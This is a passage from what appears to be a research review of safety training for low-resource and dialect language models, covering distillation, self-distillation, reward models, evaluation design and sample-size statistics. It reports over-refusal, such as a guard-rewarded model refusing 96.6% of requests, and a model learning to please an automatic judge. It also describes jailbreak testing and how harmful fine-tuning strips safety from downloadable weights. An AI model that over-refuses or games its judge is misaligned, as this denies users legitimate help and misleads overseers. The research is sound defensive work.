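Results from 2024 were much worse. In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues translated HH-RLHF, an English preference dataset, and used it to train Llama-2-7B in five high-resource languages and five low-resource ones, including Hausa and Igbo. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) lowered the share of harmful answers from 77.4% to 57.4% in the high-resource languages, but only from 80.4% to 70.6% in the low-resource ones. Adding reinforcement learning after SFT brought the rate in the low-resource languages back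 up to 78.0%.

They concluded that the problem begins in pre-training, when the model sees too little text in these languages. They tested this directly by repeating SFT on a version of Llama 2 with extra multilingual pre-training. The result is unconvincing, because harmful answers fell by a further 2.4 points in both low-resource and high-resource languages.

A weak training method probably caused part of the failure. The model still gave harmful answers to more than half of the prompts in English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French, so it had not learned to refuse properly in any of them. The team also relied on a small translation model to translate the training data, the test prompts and the replies. In the same year, *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) reported strong results across six languages, for both global and local harms, with little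 loss of general performance.

The pre-training explanation still fits the later evidence fairly well. Singlish is close to English, and Azmi and colleagues worked with models built for the region. The results were least convincing in Hausa, which Qwen2.5-7B can barely write. It therefore makes sense to teach a model the language before training it to refuse in that language. El Mekki and colleagues have already taught NileChat Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, so it may respond to safety training more like the Singlish model than the Hausa one.

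### When the preference signal is a coin flip

Reinforcement learning failed in Shen and colleagues' experiment because the rewards were unreliable in low-resource languages. They came from a reward model, a separate model that scores answers. Given a better and a worse answer, this model picked the better one 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages but only 49.4% of the time in low-resource ones, about the same as the 50% expected from guessing. An extra training technique raised the low-resource figure only to 49.9%.

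Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues also described the signal in low-resource languages as a coin flip, with an accuracy of 49% to 50%, in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (ICML 2026). They argue that safety training after pre-training can't solve the problem alone. Their figures probably restate the 2024 measurement, which they match closely, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

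DPO doesn't need a reward model, and a team can reuse the labels from the English pairs. But the labels are useful only if the translated answers still differ in safety. In the uncorrected Hausa data, the pairs often contained two safe answers of different quality, so the model could learn little about safety from them.

A team that generates new pairs, as Neuwinger and colleagues did, again needs a judge that understands both answers. They rechecked a sample of their results with judges from another model family. These judges agreed only moderately with the original judge about which answers were harmful, mainly because the original was stricter, but the large drops in attack success rate remained.

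### Can small models learn from automatic judges?

In *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026) tested whether four chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, each with 1 to 2 billion parameters, could learn to be safe without human labels. They first removed most of the models' existing safety by fine-tuning them on 15,582 harmful questions and answers.

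Their method, Self-MOA, then runs in a loop. One helper model expands harmful prompts and another disguises their purpose. The small model answers each prompt several times, and two automatic judges score the answers, one for safety and one for helpfulness. Answers with sufficiently different scores become preference pairs. Once there are about 1,000 pairs, the small model trains on them with a version of DPO that uses both scores, and the loop continues with new attacks on the improved model. Each model went through five to eight of these training stages.

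On harmful prompts, the average safety score improved by 41.2% over the weakened models. Self-MOA also did 17.1% better than the same kind of training on about 70,000 human-labelled examples, even though it used only a sixth to an eleventh as much data. People who rated a sample of answers also preferred it on safety, by a smaller margin of about 8%. (These are relative changes in scores, so they can't be compared with the ASRs above.)

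So small size alone doesn't prevent a model from learning safer behaviour from automatic supervision. But the experiment was entirely in English, which has good judges. In Moroccan Arabic, the loop would depend on a judge that might miss insults in dialect or rate nonsense as safe. The models had also been safety-trained before the team weakened them, and recovering an ability may be easier than learning it for the first time.

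### How much data, and at what cost?

| Project | Training data | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 2,014 prompts with safe answers | Up to 2.8 points on Indonesian benchmarks, over-refusal unknown |
| Hausa (SFT) | 3,000 to 10,000 examples | False refusals up from 9.6% to between 24.5% and 40.5% |
| Self-MOA | Roughly 6,000 to 12,000 pairs | Helpfulness down 4.1% on harmless prompts |
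| Singlish (SFT, then KTO) | 25,000 samples | Instruction-following score down from 78.7 to 71.5 |
| 44 languages | About 400,000 mixed examples for Llama and Olmo, plus preference pairs | Maths scores down by 3 to 15.5 points |

These are the amounts each team used, not the minimum needed. Only the Hausa study compared different amounts of data in a low-resource language, and it varied translation quality at the same time.

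The side effects each team found also depend on what it measured. The Indonesian training seems to do the least harm, but it was tested on multiple-choice benchmarks, which can't show whether a chatbot refuses ordinary questions. The large loss in maths may come, as Neuwinger and colleagues suspect, from the general instructions they mixed in rather than from the refusals.

El Mekki and colleagues fine-tuned NileChat on 2.6 million prompts, so even 25,000 safety examples would add only about 1%. It would be harder to find Egyptian and Moroccan speakers to correct the prompts, and someone to write refusals that sound natural in each dialect. A larger model could draft those refusals, as GPT-4o did for Indonesian and Singlish, but the speakers would still have to check them.

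## Can a teacher supply the missing safety?

Large safety-trained models write refusals faster and more cheaply than people do. A team could send one of them thousands of harmful prompts and train a student model on the replies. The student would then see many harmful requests with good answers, which are rare in training data built from ordinary questions. The plan is sensible, but the first team to try it across many languages ended up with less safe students.

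### When a teacher's safe answers backfire

In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Max Zhang, Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's o1-mini answer 28,190 harmful prompts in ten languages from the XSafety dataset. They then used LoRA to fine-tune three chat models on the answers. They tested the fine-tuned models on MultiJail, which has 3,150 harmful prompts in ten languages, including Arabic, Swahili and Javanese. GPT-4o labelled each response safe, unsafe or invalid (incoherent or irrelevant).

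On this test, o1-mini itself gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of the prompts. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers from its students.

| Student | Before | Trained on all answers | Trained on plain refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |

Gemma's rate quadrupled to an average of 19.7% over five runs, and training all the weights instead of using LoRA gave 19.8%. Qwen's smaller increase was also statistically reliable, but Llama's was not (p ≈ 0.73). Llama's four runs average 12.4%, almost exactly its starting rate. (The paper gives 12.73%, which doesn't match its own list of runs.) Llama still gave more invalid answers in three of the four runs, so the training did some damage. The rate also rose in larger students, from 3.2% to 11.6% in Llama-2-13B and from 4.8% to 11.6% in Gemma-3-12B.

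Max Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the style of o1-mini's answers. An automatic judge classed 57% of them as plain refusals and 33% as "boundary" answers, which are safe but discuss the sensitive subject at length. Asked whether Hitler had some good ideas, o1-mini mentioned motorways and employment, then explained why nobody can separate them from his crimes. The Gemma student's answer became a list of ideas that had appealed to Germans at the time, including antisemitism. The student had learned to engage with the question but was much worse than o1-mini at judging how to do so.

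Trained on only the plain refusals, Llama and Qwen became safer than they had been at the start, while Gemma still gave more than twice as many unsafe answers as before. This doesn't quite prove that boundary answers were the cause, because the filter also removed 2,734 answers that the judge had put in neither class, including any in which o1-mini complied with the request. The team didn't measure over-refusal, which training on 16,000 refusals and no helpful answers could easily cause. Scores on maths problems fell by 4 to 9 points with or without the filter.

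Qwen3-8B's Swahili results are relevant to the worry that fluency without refusals makes a model more dangerous. Before training, 87% of its answers to Swahili prompts were invalid. The training data contained no Swahili, but after training the invalid share fell by about ten points and the unsafe share rose by about as much. By contrast, Llama's invalid answers in Javanese halved and its safe answers increased sharply.

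### Correcting the student's own answers

Those students learned only from text that o1-mini had written. On-policy distillation instead corrects answers that the student writes itself, and its loss starts from a comparison of whole answers:

D = Σ_y S(y | x) · log [S(y | x) ÷ T(y | x)]

S(y | x) is the student's probability of giving the complete answer y to the prompt x, and T(y | x) is the teacher's. Ordinary logit distillation uses the forward KL divergence, which weights each disagreement between the two by the teacher's probability. The reverse KL divergence weights it by the student's, so an answer that the student gives often counts heavily even if the teacher would never give it.

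Nobody can add up every possible answer, but two facts make the sum manageable. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. And weighting by S(y | x) amounts to averaging over answers that the student actually writes. This gives the on-policy loss:

L_on = average over the student's answers of Σ_c Σᵥ S(v | x, c) · [log S(v | x, c) − log T(v | x, c)]

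Here c stands for each successive beginning of an answer, and v for each token in the vocabulary. After each beginning, training compares the student's probabilities for the next token with the teacher's.

In an invented example, a user asks for help forging a passport, and each model has only two options at each of two points in its answer.

| Point in the answer | Options | Student | Teacher | Off-policy loss | On-policy loss |
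|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First word | "Sure" / "Sorry" | 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.01 / 0.99 | 0.86 | 2.09 |
| After "Sure" | Instructions / a change of mind | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.20 / 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.69 |

The off-policy column uses the forward KL divergence, and both columns weight each point by how often training reaches it. The teacher begins 1% of its answers with "Sure", so off-policy training barely affects what the student does after that word, although the two models disagree strongly there (0.01 × 1.36 ≈ 0.01). The student begins 60% of its answers with "Sure", so on-policy training reaches that point much more often (0.60 × 1.15 = 0.69). It teaches the student to back out of a bad start, which the teacher's text almost never contains.

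It is useful for a student to learn to back out of a harmful answer it has started, because fine-tuning on harmless data does much of its damage to safety in the first few tokens of a response. If later training makes "Sure" a likely opening again, a student that learned only to open with "Sorry" has not learned to refuse after that point.

### Passing on native safety

In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues tested whether safety taught this way survives further training. Their teacher was SafeLM, which Maini and colleagues had pre-trained on rewritten harmful text. The student was SmolLM2-1.7B, an ordinary base model with the same size and tokeniser.

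The student continued prompts from SafeLM's safety corpus, and SafeLM's probabilities corrected each continuation. These corrections made up 70% of the loss. The other 30% was ordinary cross-entropy on instruction data, including safety examples, so that the student also learned to act as an assistant. The team then fine-tuned every model for one pass over the GSM8K maths problems. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) on four English benchmarks and the average score on four tests of general ability, both in percent.

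| Training | Teacher | ASR before maths | ASR after maths | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | None | 2.58 | 14.16 | 48.00 |
| On-policy distillation | A model with ordinary safety training | 1.78 | 15.82 | 48.12 |
| Off-policy distillation | SafeLM | 0.31 | 15.47 | 46.51 |
| On-policy distillation | SafeLM | 0.16 | 5.16 | 48.20 |
| SafeLM with ordinary safety training | – | 0.16 | 0.80 | 27.42 |

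All five models looked safe before the maths training. Afterwards, only the student that had both SafeLM as its teacher and on-policy correction still had a low rate. It also kept its general ability, which SafeLM largely lacks.

The second row is the most sobering for a project that relies on a safety-trained teacher. Most chat models get their safety from training after pre-training, and here a teacher of that kind gave the student no lasting protection, even with the better method. (Maini and colleagues had measured larger increases after training on the same maths problems, so this round of fine-tuning was probably milder.)

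#### Students from another family

Shang and colleagues also tried two larger base models from Meta, which use a different tokeniser. One tokeniser might keep "passport" whole while another splits it in two, so the models' probabilities can't be compared position by position. They instead grouped the tokens that cover the same stretch of text, combined the probabilities within each group and compared the groups.

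After maths training, the distilled Llama-3.2-3B had an attack success rate (ASR) of 11.57%, against 18.74% with ordinary safety training alone. For Llama-3-8B, the figures were 11.86% and 16.66%. So safety can pass from a small model to one more than four times its size, although much of it is lost. On JailbreakBench alone, however, the distilled 8B model did slightly worse than the ordinary one (18% against 15%). Careful matching of teacher and student tokens was also essential. With a cruder method that pairs tokens by position, the 3B student's ASR was 23.58%, which is worse than the 18.74% it had without a teacher.

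#### Harmful fine-tuning

The protection is weaker against someone who wants to remove it. The team replaced part of the maths data with harmful questions and answers, then tested the SmolLM2 students on a separate set of harmful questions. With no harmful data, the attack success rate was 21.4% for the distilled student and 38.4% for the student given ordinary safety training. With 10% harmful data, the rates rose to 51.0% and 57.4%, and at 20% or more the gap closed. SafeLM itself had a rate of 23.2% when a fifth of the data was harmful. A distilled student is therefore a better starting point for well-intentioned adaptation, but anyone who can download its weights can still undo its safety with a modest amount of harmful data.

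#### Missing knowledge

The same method can remove knowledge from a finished model. The team used one of O'Brien and colleagues' models, pre-trained without dangerous biology, to teach Zephyr-7B, which had that knowledge. The student then scored 31.3% on a test of the biology, and 32.0% after maths training. A standard unlearning method initially lowered the score further, to 28.1%, but it rose to 36.3% after the same maths training. The distilled student had weaker general ability, averaging 51.4% compared with 56.9% for the model given standard unlearning.

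SafeLM learned from English text, so its next-word probabilities for a Moroccan Arabic answer are nearly useless for training a dialect model. A team could distil from it in English and hope that the result carries over to the dialect, but English refusals have a poor record in other languages. A teacher that can write the dialect would be better.

### Using the model as its own teacher

A chat model that refuses harmful requests well in English but badly in Javanese already has most of what it needs to refuse them in Javanese. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses two copies of such a model. The student copy gets a harmful prompt in Javanese. The teacher copy gets the same prompt with its English version and an instruction to reason in English and answer in Javanese. Training moves the student's probabilities towards those of the teacher,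 which stays frozen. The method needs translated prompts but no written answers. Those answers would have cost the team about $650 for ordinary fine-tuning and $1,200 for preference optimisation.

The loss also gives the most weight to tokens that the teacher gives a high probability and the student gives a low one, as with the first word of a refusal. This weighting helped, though the method worked fairly well without it.

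The team trained on XSafety prompts in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, then tested on MultiJail. They counted invalid answers as successful attacks when calculating the attack success rate (ASR), shown here in percent.

| Model | Prompts | Before | Off-policy | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | All ten languages | 21.2 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| | Arabic | 11.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| | Swahili | 69.5 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
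| Qwen3-8B | All ten languages | 21.7 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| | Arabic | 12.7 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| | Swahili | 94.9 | 63.8 | 67.6 |

Llama improved in Swahili even though the training data contained none. Qwen still fails in Swahili mostly because it doesn't know the language, which it can't teach itself. After off-policy training, its failure rate is 63.8%, of which 57.1 points are invalid answers and 6.7 are unsafe ones.

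On-policy training has no clear advantage here, but this may still be consistent with Shang and colleagues' results. In their experiment, the off-policy student of SafeLM also looked almost as safe as the on-policy one until the maths training. Qin and colleagues' main tests involve no further fine-tuning, so they couldn't have revealed a difference that appears only after it.

Their results are also a useful comparison for o1-mini's failure, because both teams trained Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B on XSafety prompts and tested them on MultiJail. When Qin and colleagues, for comparison, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on another model's safe answers to these prompts, its ASR fell from 21.2% to 8.5%. So training on another model's answers needn't make a student less safe. But Llama lost a lot of ability, with its score on multilingual maths problems falling from 56.0% to 20.8%. After on-policy self-distillation,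 that score was 58.1%.

The results depend heavily on what the teacher copy sees. When the team showed it a finished refusal instead of the English prompt and the reasoning instruction, Llama's attack success rate was 11.6%, and its general knowledge score fell from 48.2% to 18.6%. The main results don't cover over-refusal, which is a gap because the method trains only on harmful prompts.

Kakugo looks like a good place to try this method. Granite can refuse in English, the adapted students can write the new language, and the only new material needed would be a set of translated harmful prompts. Devine and colleagues would first have to check that their fine-tuning hadn't already weakened the English refusals, because the method copies them.

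#### Checking the teacher first

Self-distillation works only if the extra context makes the teacher copy safer than the student. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, suggest a way to check this before any training. They give a model harmful prompts with and without a safety instruction, and calculate the "teacher flip rate":

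flip rate = prompts where the instruction turns an unsafe answer into a safe one ÷ all harmful prompts

Fu and colleagues tried three instructions on each of three reasoning models, with flip rates ranging from 9% to 78%. In every model, instructions with higher flip rates produced safer students. Nine runs aren't many, but the pattern makes sense because a teacher that behaves just like the student can't correct it. The researchers also pair harmless prompts with a second instruction that encourages the teacher copy to be helpful. This guards against over-refusal, and a multilingual project could do the same. In their English tests, the method's advantage over training on fixed answers was greatest for the smaller models.

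Researchers could quickly run the same check on NileChat by writing a few safety instructions in Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, putting each in front of a few hundred harmful prompts, and counting how many answers change. If almost none changed, that would rule out self-distillation, at least with those instructions.

### Students that never learned to refuse

A model like NileChat could plausibly have a low flip rate. In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) state the limit for their own method, which takes self-distillation to an extreme. They build the teacher by adding the refusal direction to the model's activations, which makes it refuse both harmful and harmless prompts. The student then trains on 100 harmful prompts, and the loss compares only 50 tokens associated with refusing, such as "Sorry" and "illegal".

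For Qwen2.5-7B's chat version, the average attack success rate over seven benchmarks fell from 4.59% to 1.48%, with no loss of general ability. Llama-3-8B barely changed, from 3.75% to 3.54%. The team lists as a limitation that the method requires a model that can already refuse, which they say is true of modern instruction-tuned models but not of purely pre-trained ones. If a model hasn't learned to refuse, there is no useful direction to add.

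This kind of training can make a model much less safe when the refusal signal is weak, as one of the team's own tests shows. They normally pick the 50 tokens from the steered teacher's answers. When they picked them from the unsteered Llama-3-8B's answers instead, they got mostly line breaks, and training on those raised the model's ASR on JailbreakBench from 1% to 75%.

The reverse KL divergence adds a difficulty of its own, even with an excellent outside teacher. Training changes a token's logit, the raw score behind its probability, and the slope of the loss determines by how much:

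slope for token v = S(v) · [log (S(v) ÷ T(v)) − D]

D is the reverse KL divergence at that point in the answer. Because the slope is multiplied by S(v), it is small for anything the student rarely says. Suppose a student begins its answer with a refusal once in 10,000 times, the teacher does so nine times in ten, and both otherwise use the same compliant opening. The slope for the refusal is about −0.0011. With the forward KL divergence, the slope is S(v) − T(v), or about −0.9, which is almost 800 times as steep. Reverse KL is good at making a student settle on one of the things it already does, but it's slow to introduce something new. Shang and colleagues compare only the student's most likely tokens, so in their version a refusal that rare might not enter the loss at all.

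Their students were base models and still became safe, presumably because the other 30% of the loss trained them directly on written refusals. That gave the on-policy part refusals to strengthen. Fu and colleagues avoid some of the problem by weighting the forward and reverse divergences equally, though no choice of divergence helps if the teacher copy doesn't refuse either.

NileChat's starting model may have had some tendency to refuse, but a team can't count on that, and NileChat has since learned from the translated instructions to answer. It would be safer to start with supervised fine-tuning on refusals in both dialects, plus harmless requests that resemble the refused ones, and only then use on-policy distillation to make the new behaviour last.

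### Which teacher suits a small student?

A bigger and safer teacher isn't always better. Most of the evidence comes from deliberative alignment, a form of response distillation in which the teacher receives written safety rules, reasons about a harmful request and then answers it. The student trains on the request, the reasoning and the answer, but not on the rules.

*EASE* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared teachers for the chat version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, using 10,000 harmful prompts for training and 250 disguised ones, such as requests presented as fiction, for testing. Reasoning models were better teachers than ordinary chat models, and smaller reasoning models were better than larger ones. The paper suggests that a very capable teacher's reasoning is too complex for a small student to follow. But a 7-billion-parameter teacher was too weak. It sometimes gave harmful answers, and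 its students did poorly even after a guard model removed those answers from the data.

They chose a 14-billion-parameter student of DeepSeek-R1. This is a surprising choice of safety teacher because R1's students often comply with harmful requests in other tests. It suggests that a teacher's usual safety matters less than how well it reasons about the rules it is given, provided that someone filters its outputs.

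Reasoning about every request makes a small model slow, so Shi and colleagues added a second training stage. They trained the model to reason about 1,500 disguised prompts that the original student had failed to refuse, and to respond without reasoning to 1,000 plainly harmful requests and 1,750 ordinary ones. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR), in percent, on 2,000 disguised requests from WildJailbreak.

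| Student (chat version) | Before | Refusals only | Reasoning about every request | EASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 42.79 | 23.26 | 11.70 | 6.90 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.70 | 18.50 | 11.20 | 5.35 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.50 | 12.73 | 11.10 | 3.35 |

The students trained only on refusals saw the same harmful prompts, so the reasoning itself evidently helped with disguised requests. Plain requests left little room for improvement, since Qwen2.5-3B's ASR on StrongREJECT started at only 2.24%. The 1.5B model's answers to everyday reasoning questions averaged 31 tokens with EASE, compared with 317 when it reasoned about everything. The scores on disguised requests may slightly overstate EASE's benefit, because some of its training prompts came from the training half of WildJailbreak. All of this work was in English and used students that could already refuse.

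#### Does teacher size matter?

In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) repeated the comparison on a larger scale and didn't find the same pattern. They paired seven reasoning teachers of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters with six student chat models of 0.5 to 14 billion. Larger teachers gave safer answers to the training prompts, but their students weren't consistently safer or less safe. Some pairings worked better than others, even when teacher and student came from the same original model.

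Students of the smallest teachers consistently lost the most in general ability. Qwen2.5-14B lost about half of its score after training on the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Because no rule predicts the best teacher, a team would do well to try two or three on a small sample of prompts and test the resulting students for both safety and ability.

Pathmanathan and Huang then had each student answer every harmful prompt eight times to find where the remaining unsafe answers came from. For many of the prompts that a student had failed on a single try, more than half of the eight answers were safe. The student's token probabilities were closer to those of its starting model, before safety training, on unsafe answers than on safe ones. The student had learned to reason like its teacher, but it kept some of its old behaviour, which appeared at random.

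This suggests a way to choose among several answers. The team compared the student's activations at the end of each answer with the starting model's, and kept the answer where they differed most. On average, this reduced the ASR by 28% to 35% relative to its previous level, depending on the benchmark, but general ability also fell by roughly 8% to 11%. The method also requires generating eight answers and running a second model, which removes much of the benefit of using a small one.

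Even when a teacher is used deliberately to teach safety, the starting model still accounts for much of what goes wrong, as it did for students trained on ordinary answers.

### A developer that used both clean data and a teacher

Reflection, an American company, had far more resources for its first open-weight model, the 501-billion-parameter Beam, than any dialect project. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection filtered the pre-training data and also trained an expert for coding and other work with tools, and a separate "alignment teacher" for dealing with people. It then merged its experts into one model with on-policy distillation.

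People rated the model's responses on nine qualities, including whether it handled sensitive content responsibly without over-refusing. The team used these ratings to calibrate the automatic judge that rewarded the alignment teacher. They collected new ratings on the latest versions every two weeks, because a model in training can learn to earn high scores from an automatic judge with responses that people don't like.

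Even so, the teacher picked up unwanted habits. Some of its training tasks required it to ask a simulated customer for missing details, and it began asking unnecessary questions in other conversations. Reflection added penalties for these questions and for unwarranted refusals. A team that uses another company's teacher can't correct it this way, and may not notice the habit until it appears in the student.

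The team also wanted Beam to admit when it didn't know a fact, but early versions rarely did, so reinforcement learning had almost nothing to reward. They first fine-tuned it on examples in which about two-thirds of the answers were admissions of ignorance. These were factual questions rather than harmful ones, but a dialect model that never refuses would need the same kind of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning.

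After all this, Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones.

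## What must be tested and put in place before release?

El Mekki and colleagues advise anyone who deploys NileChat to test its safety first. Comparing several models on the same prompts, in every form of the language that users will type, and having native speakers check the scores is more useful than measuring a single attack success rate (ASR) for the finished model. A single ASR can't show whether adaptation changed the model's safety, or whether a low score means the model refused harmful requests or misunderstood them.

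### Which models to compare

A developer should run the same prompts through the teacher, the starting model, the adapted student, and the student after safety training.

| Comparison | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Teacher in English and in the dialect | Whether the teacher was safe in the language it taught |
| Teacher and adapted student | Whether the student refuses what its teacher refuses |
| Starting model and adapted student, in English | Whether adaptation weakened existing refusals |
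| Starting model and adapted student, in the dialect | The combined effect of better understanding and changed refusals |
| Adapted student before and after safety training | What the training gained, and what it cost in over-refusal |

A student that refuses about as often as its teacher may have got its refusals from the starting model instead. A base model such as Qwen-2.5-3B is also hard to compare with an assistant, because it may respond to a harmful question with more questions. NileChat's developers could add Alibaba's chat version of Qwen-2.5-3B as a fifth model. Many Egyptian users could run that model instead of NileChat, so the comparison would show whether NileChat leaves them better or worse protected.

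Tests should give every chat model the chat template and system prompt that its users will have. They should also run the student without the system prompt, since people who download a model often replace it. Each question should be asked more than once. Pathmanathan and Huang found that a student can answer the same harmful prompt safely on one try and unsafely on the next. A model that answers a prompt unsafely one time in ten has a 57% chance of doing so at least once in eight tries.

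If others will be able to download the weights, the developer should also fine-tune a copy of the finished student on a few thousand harmless examples and repeat the harmful prompts on that copy. Maini and colleagues' two models looked equally safe at first but differed in safety after further training on maths.

### Which prompts to use

Each test prompt for NileChat should be written in Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, each in Arabic and Latin letters, and in Modern Standard Arabic and English. Since every version makes the same request, a difference in the answers probably comes from the language. *BanglaShield* (2026) does this for Bangla, with each prompt in the native script, in Latin letters and mixed with words from another language. Its mixed prompts were made by substituting words automatically, which doesn't always produce grammatical sentences, so native speakers should write or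 correct at least some of them.

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) points out that most safety evaluations contain no mixed-language text. Developers who include it should report those results separately. In *PolyRoute* (2026), which tests how well models route requests, not how safe they are, one fine-tuned model scored 96.2% on mixed and Latin-letter text but only 73.6% on text in native scripts, a weakness that an average would have hidden.

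The harmful prompts should include some that matter mainly where the users live. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) started from questions by 155 professionals in six African countries, including doctors, bankers and religious leaders. One question concerns a belief among young Nigerian smokers that their age protects them from the health risks. A pharmacist in Cairo or a lawyer in Casablanca could supply similar cases. Keeping a literal translation beside each localised prompt, as Oppong and colleagues did, also helps show whether the local wording changes the answer.

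Harmless prompts should cover the same subjects as the harmful ones. Among the existing Arabic sets, SalamahBench has no harmless prompts. Zaghouani and colleagues had native speakers write both kinds, but only 203 of their 2,264 Egyptian prompts are harmless, and all of those are about adult content. The Moroccan part of their dataset is better, with 652 harmless prompts about self-harm, violence and harassment. An Egyptian project would therefore have to write most of its own harmless prompts. It could follow the example of *AfriGuard*, whose pipeline produces safe and unsafe prompts for ten African languages, with human checks between the stages.

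### How to score the answers

Abdelnasser and colleagues' four types of answer (refusal, safe, controversial and unsafe) need a fifth, for incoherent or irrelevant answers. Lemofouet and colleagues concluded from their Hausa tests that refusal rate is a poor proxy for safety when a model can't write the language. An invented test with 700 harmful dialect prompts shows what a separate count adds:

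| | Refused or safe | Unsafe | Incoherent | ASR | Unsafe share of coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 140 | 70 | 490 | 10% | 33% |
| Adapted student | 490 | 140 | 70 | 20% | 22% |

The attack success rate doubled, so the adapted student is more dangerous to release. Yet when it can answer a request coherently, it responds more safely than the starting model did. A developer who saw only the attack success rate might wrongly conclude that adaptation destroyed the model's refusals.

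Every results table should report over-refusal next to the ASR. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of guard models from Alibaba, gives an extreme example. The Qwen team trained a 4-billion-parameter chat model by reinforcement learning and rewarded it whenever the guard judged its output safe. In the model's ordinary mode, the share of safe answers rose from 47.5% to 99.7%, but its refusal rate also rose, from 12.9% to 96.6%. Its scores on maths, coding and science hardly changed, so ability tests would not have revealed the problem.

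The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and only 210 harmless ones. If the refusal rate covers all of them, the model must have refused at least 135 of the harmless prompts. A second version, whose training also rewarded helpfulness and penalised refusals, refused only 5.3% of requests. One judge still rated 98.1% of its answers safe, and another rated 86.5% safe. A test that equated safety with refusal would have ranked the first version far above the second, even though the first was useless and the second was useful.

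### How many prompts are enough?

A model that gives no unsafe answers in a test may still give some to users. If its true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

| Prompts, none answered unsafely | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|
| 14 | 19.3% |
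| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A clean result in 300 prompts therefore still allows a true rate of about 1%, or 100 unsafe answers to every 10,000 similar requests.

A test result also applies only to the language tested. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) reports that a repaired Llama-3.2-1B gave no unsafe answers to 313 harmful prompts in English but 144 to the same prompts in Bengali.

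Telling two models apart takes more prompts. Suppose that one has a true ASR of 5% and the other 8%, and that a developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If each model gets its own random sample, the number of prompts per model is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0736) ÷ 0.0009 ≈ 1,055

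The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 400 prompts per model, the size of HarmBench, the developer would detect it only about 40% of the time.

Giving both models the same prompts makes the test more efficient, because McNemar's test can then ignore prompts that both answer safely or both answer unsafely, which don't show which model is safer. About 700 prompts are enough if half of the prompts that the safer model answers unsafely also get unsafe answers from the other model, and about 435 are enough if four-fifths do.

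A result based on fewer than six differing prompts is too thin to interpret. If two models were equally safe, each differing prompt would be like a coin toss, and five out of five would go in the same direction with a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25%, which is above the 5% threshold. In Abdelnasser and colleagues' tests, ALLaM's ASR for suicide and self-harm doubled from 3.6% in standard Arabic to 7.3% in Syrian Arabic, but the increase came from four prompts. Fanar's rise on intellectual property in Saudi Arabic was better supported, with 34 prompts unsafe only in the dialect and 14 only in standard Arabic.

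Comparing dialects separately on every harm also raises the risk of false positives. Abdelnasser and colleagues made 165 such comparisons and corrected for the number of tests, because about eight would look significant by chance even if dialect made no difference. A small project could choose a few comparisons in advance, such as overall ASR in each dialect, and treat the rest as leads to follow up.

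These calculations assume independent prompts. Three hundred prompts from 30 templates contain less information than 300 separate requests, and translating 300 prompts into five dialects doesn't produce 1,500 independent ones.

### Can an automatic judge replace native speakers?

Testing four models on 700 prompts, each in six forms, produces 16,800 answers, not counting answers to harmless prompts. Few projects can pay people to read them all, so most use a language model or a guard model as a judge. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a survey of this practice, found that researchers still validate their judges mostly in English.

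A few studies in other languages make direct comparisons with human judgments. Abdelnasser and colleagues had two experts label 1,440 answers from Arabic models and a third settle disagreements. Zaghouani and colleagues had one person recheck 242 answers. *IndicSafe* (2026) used 18 bilingual annotators for 3,000 answers in South Asian languages.

| Study | Judge | Agreement with human labels | Cohen's kappa |
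|---|---|---|---|
| Abdelnasser and colleagues | Qwen3Guard-8B | 84.7% | – |
| | Llama Guard 4 | 65.3% | – |
| | PolyGuard-7B | 59.0% | – |
| | One expert against the other | 85.8% | 0.71 |
| Zaghouani and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 77.7% | 0.44 |
| *IndicSafe* | GPT-4o | – | 0.64 |

Cohen's kappa discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

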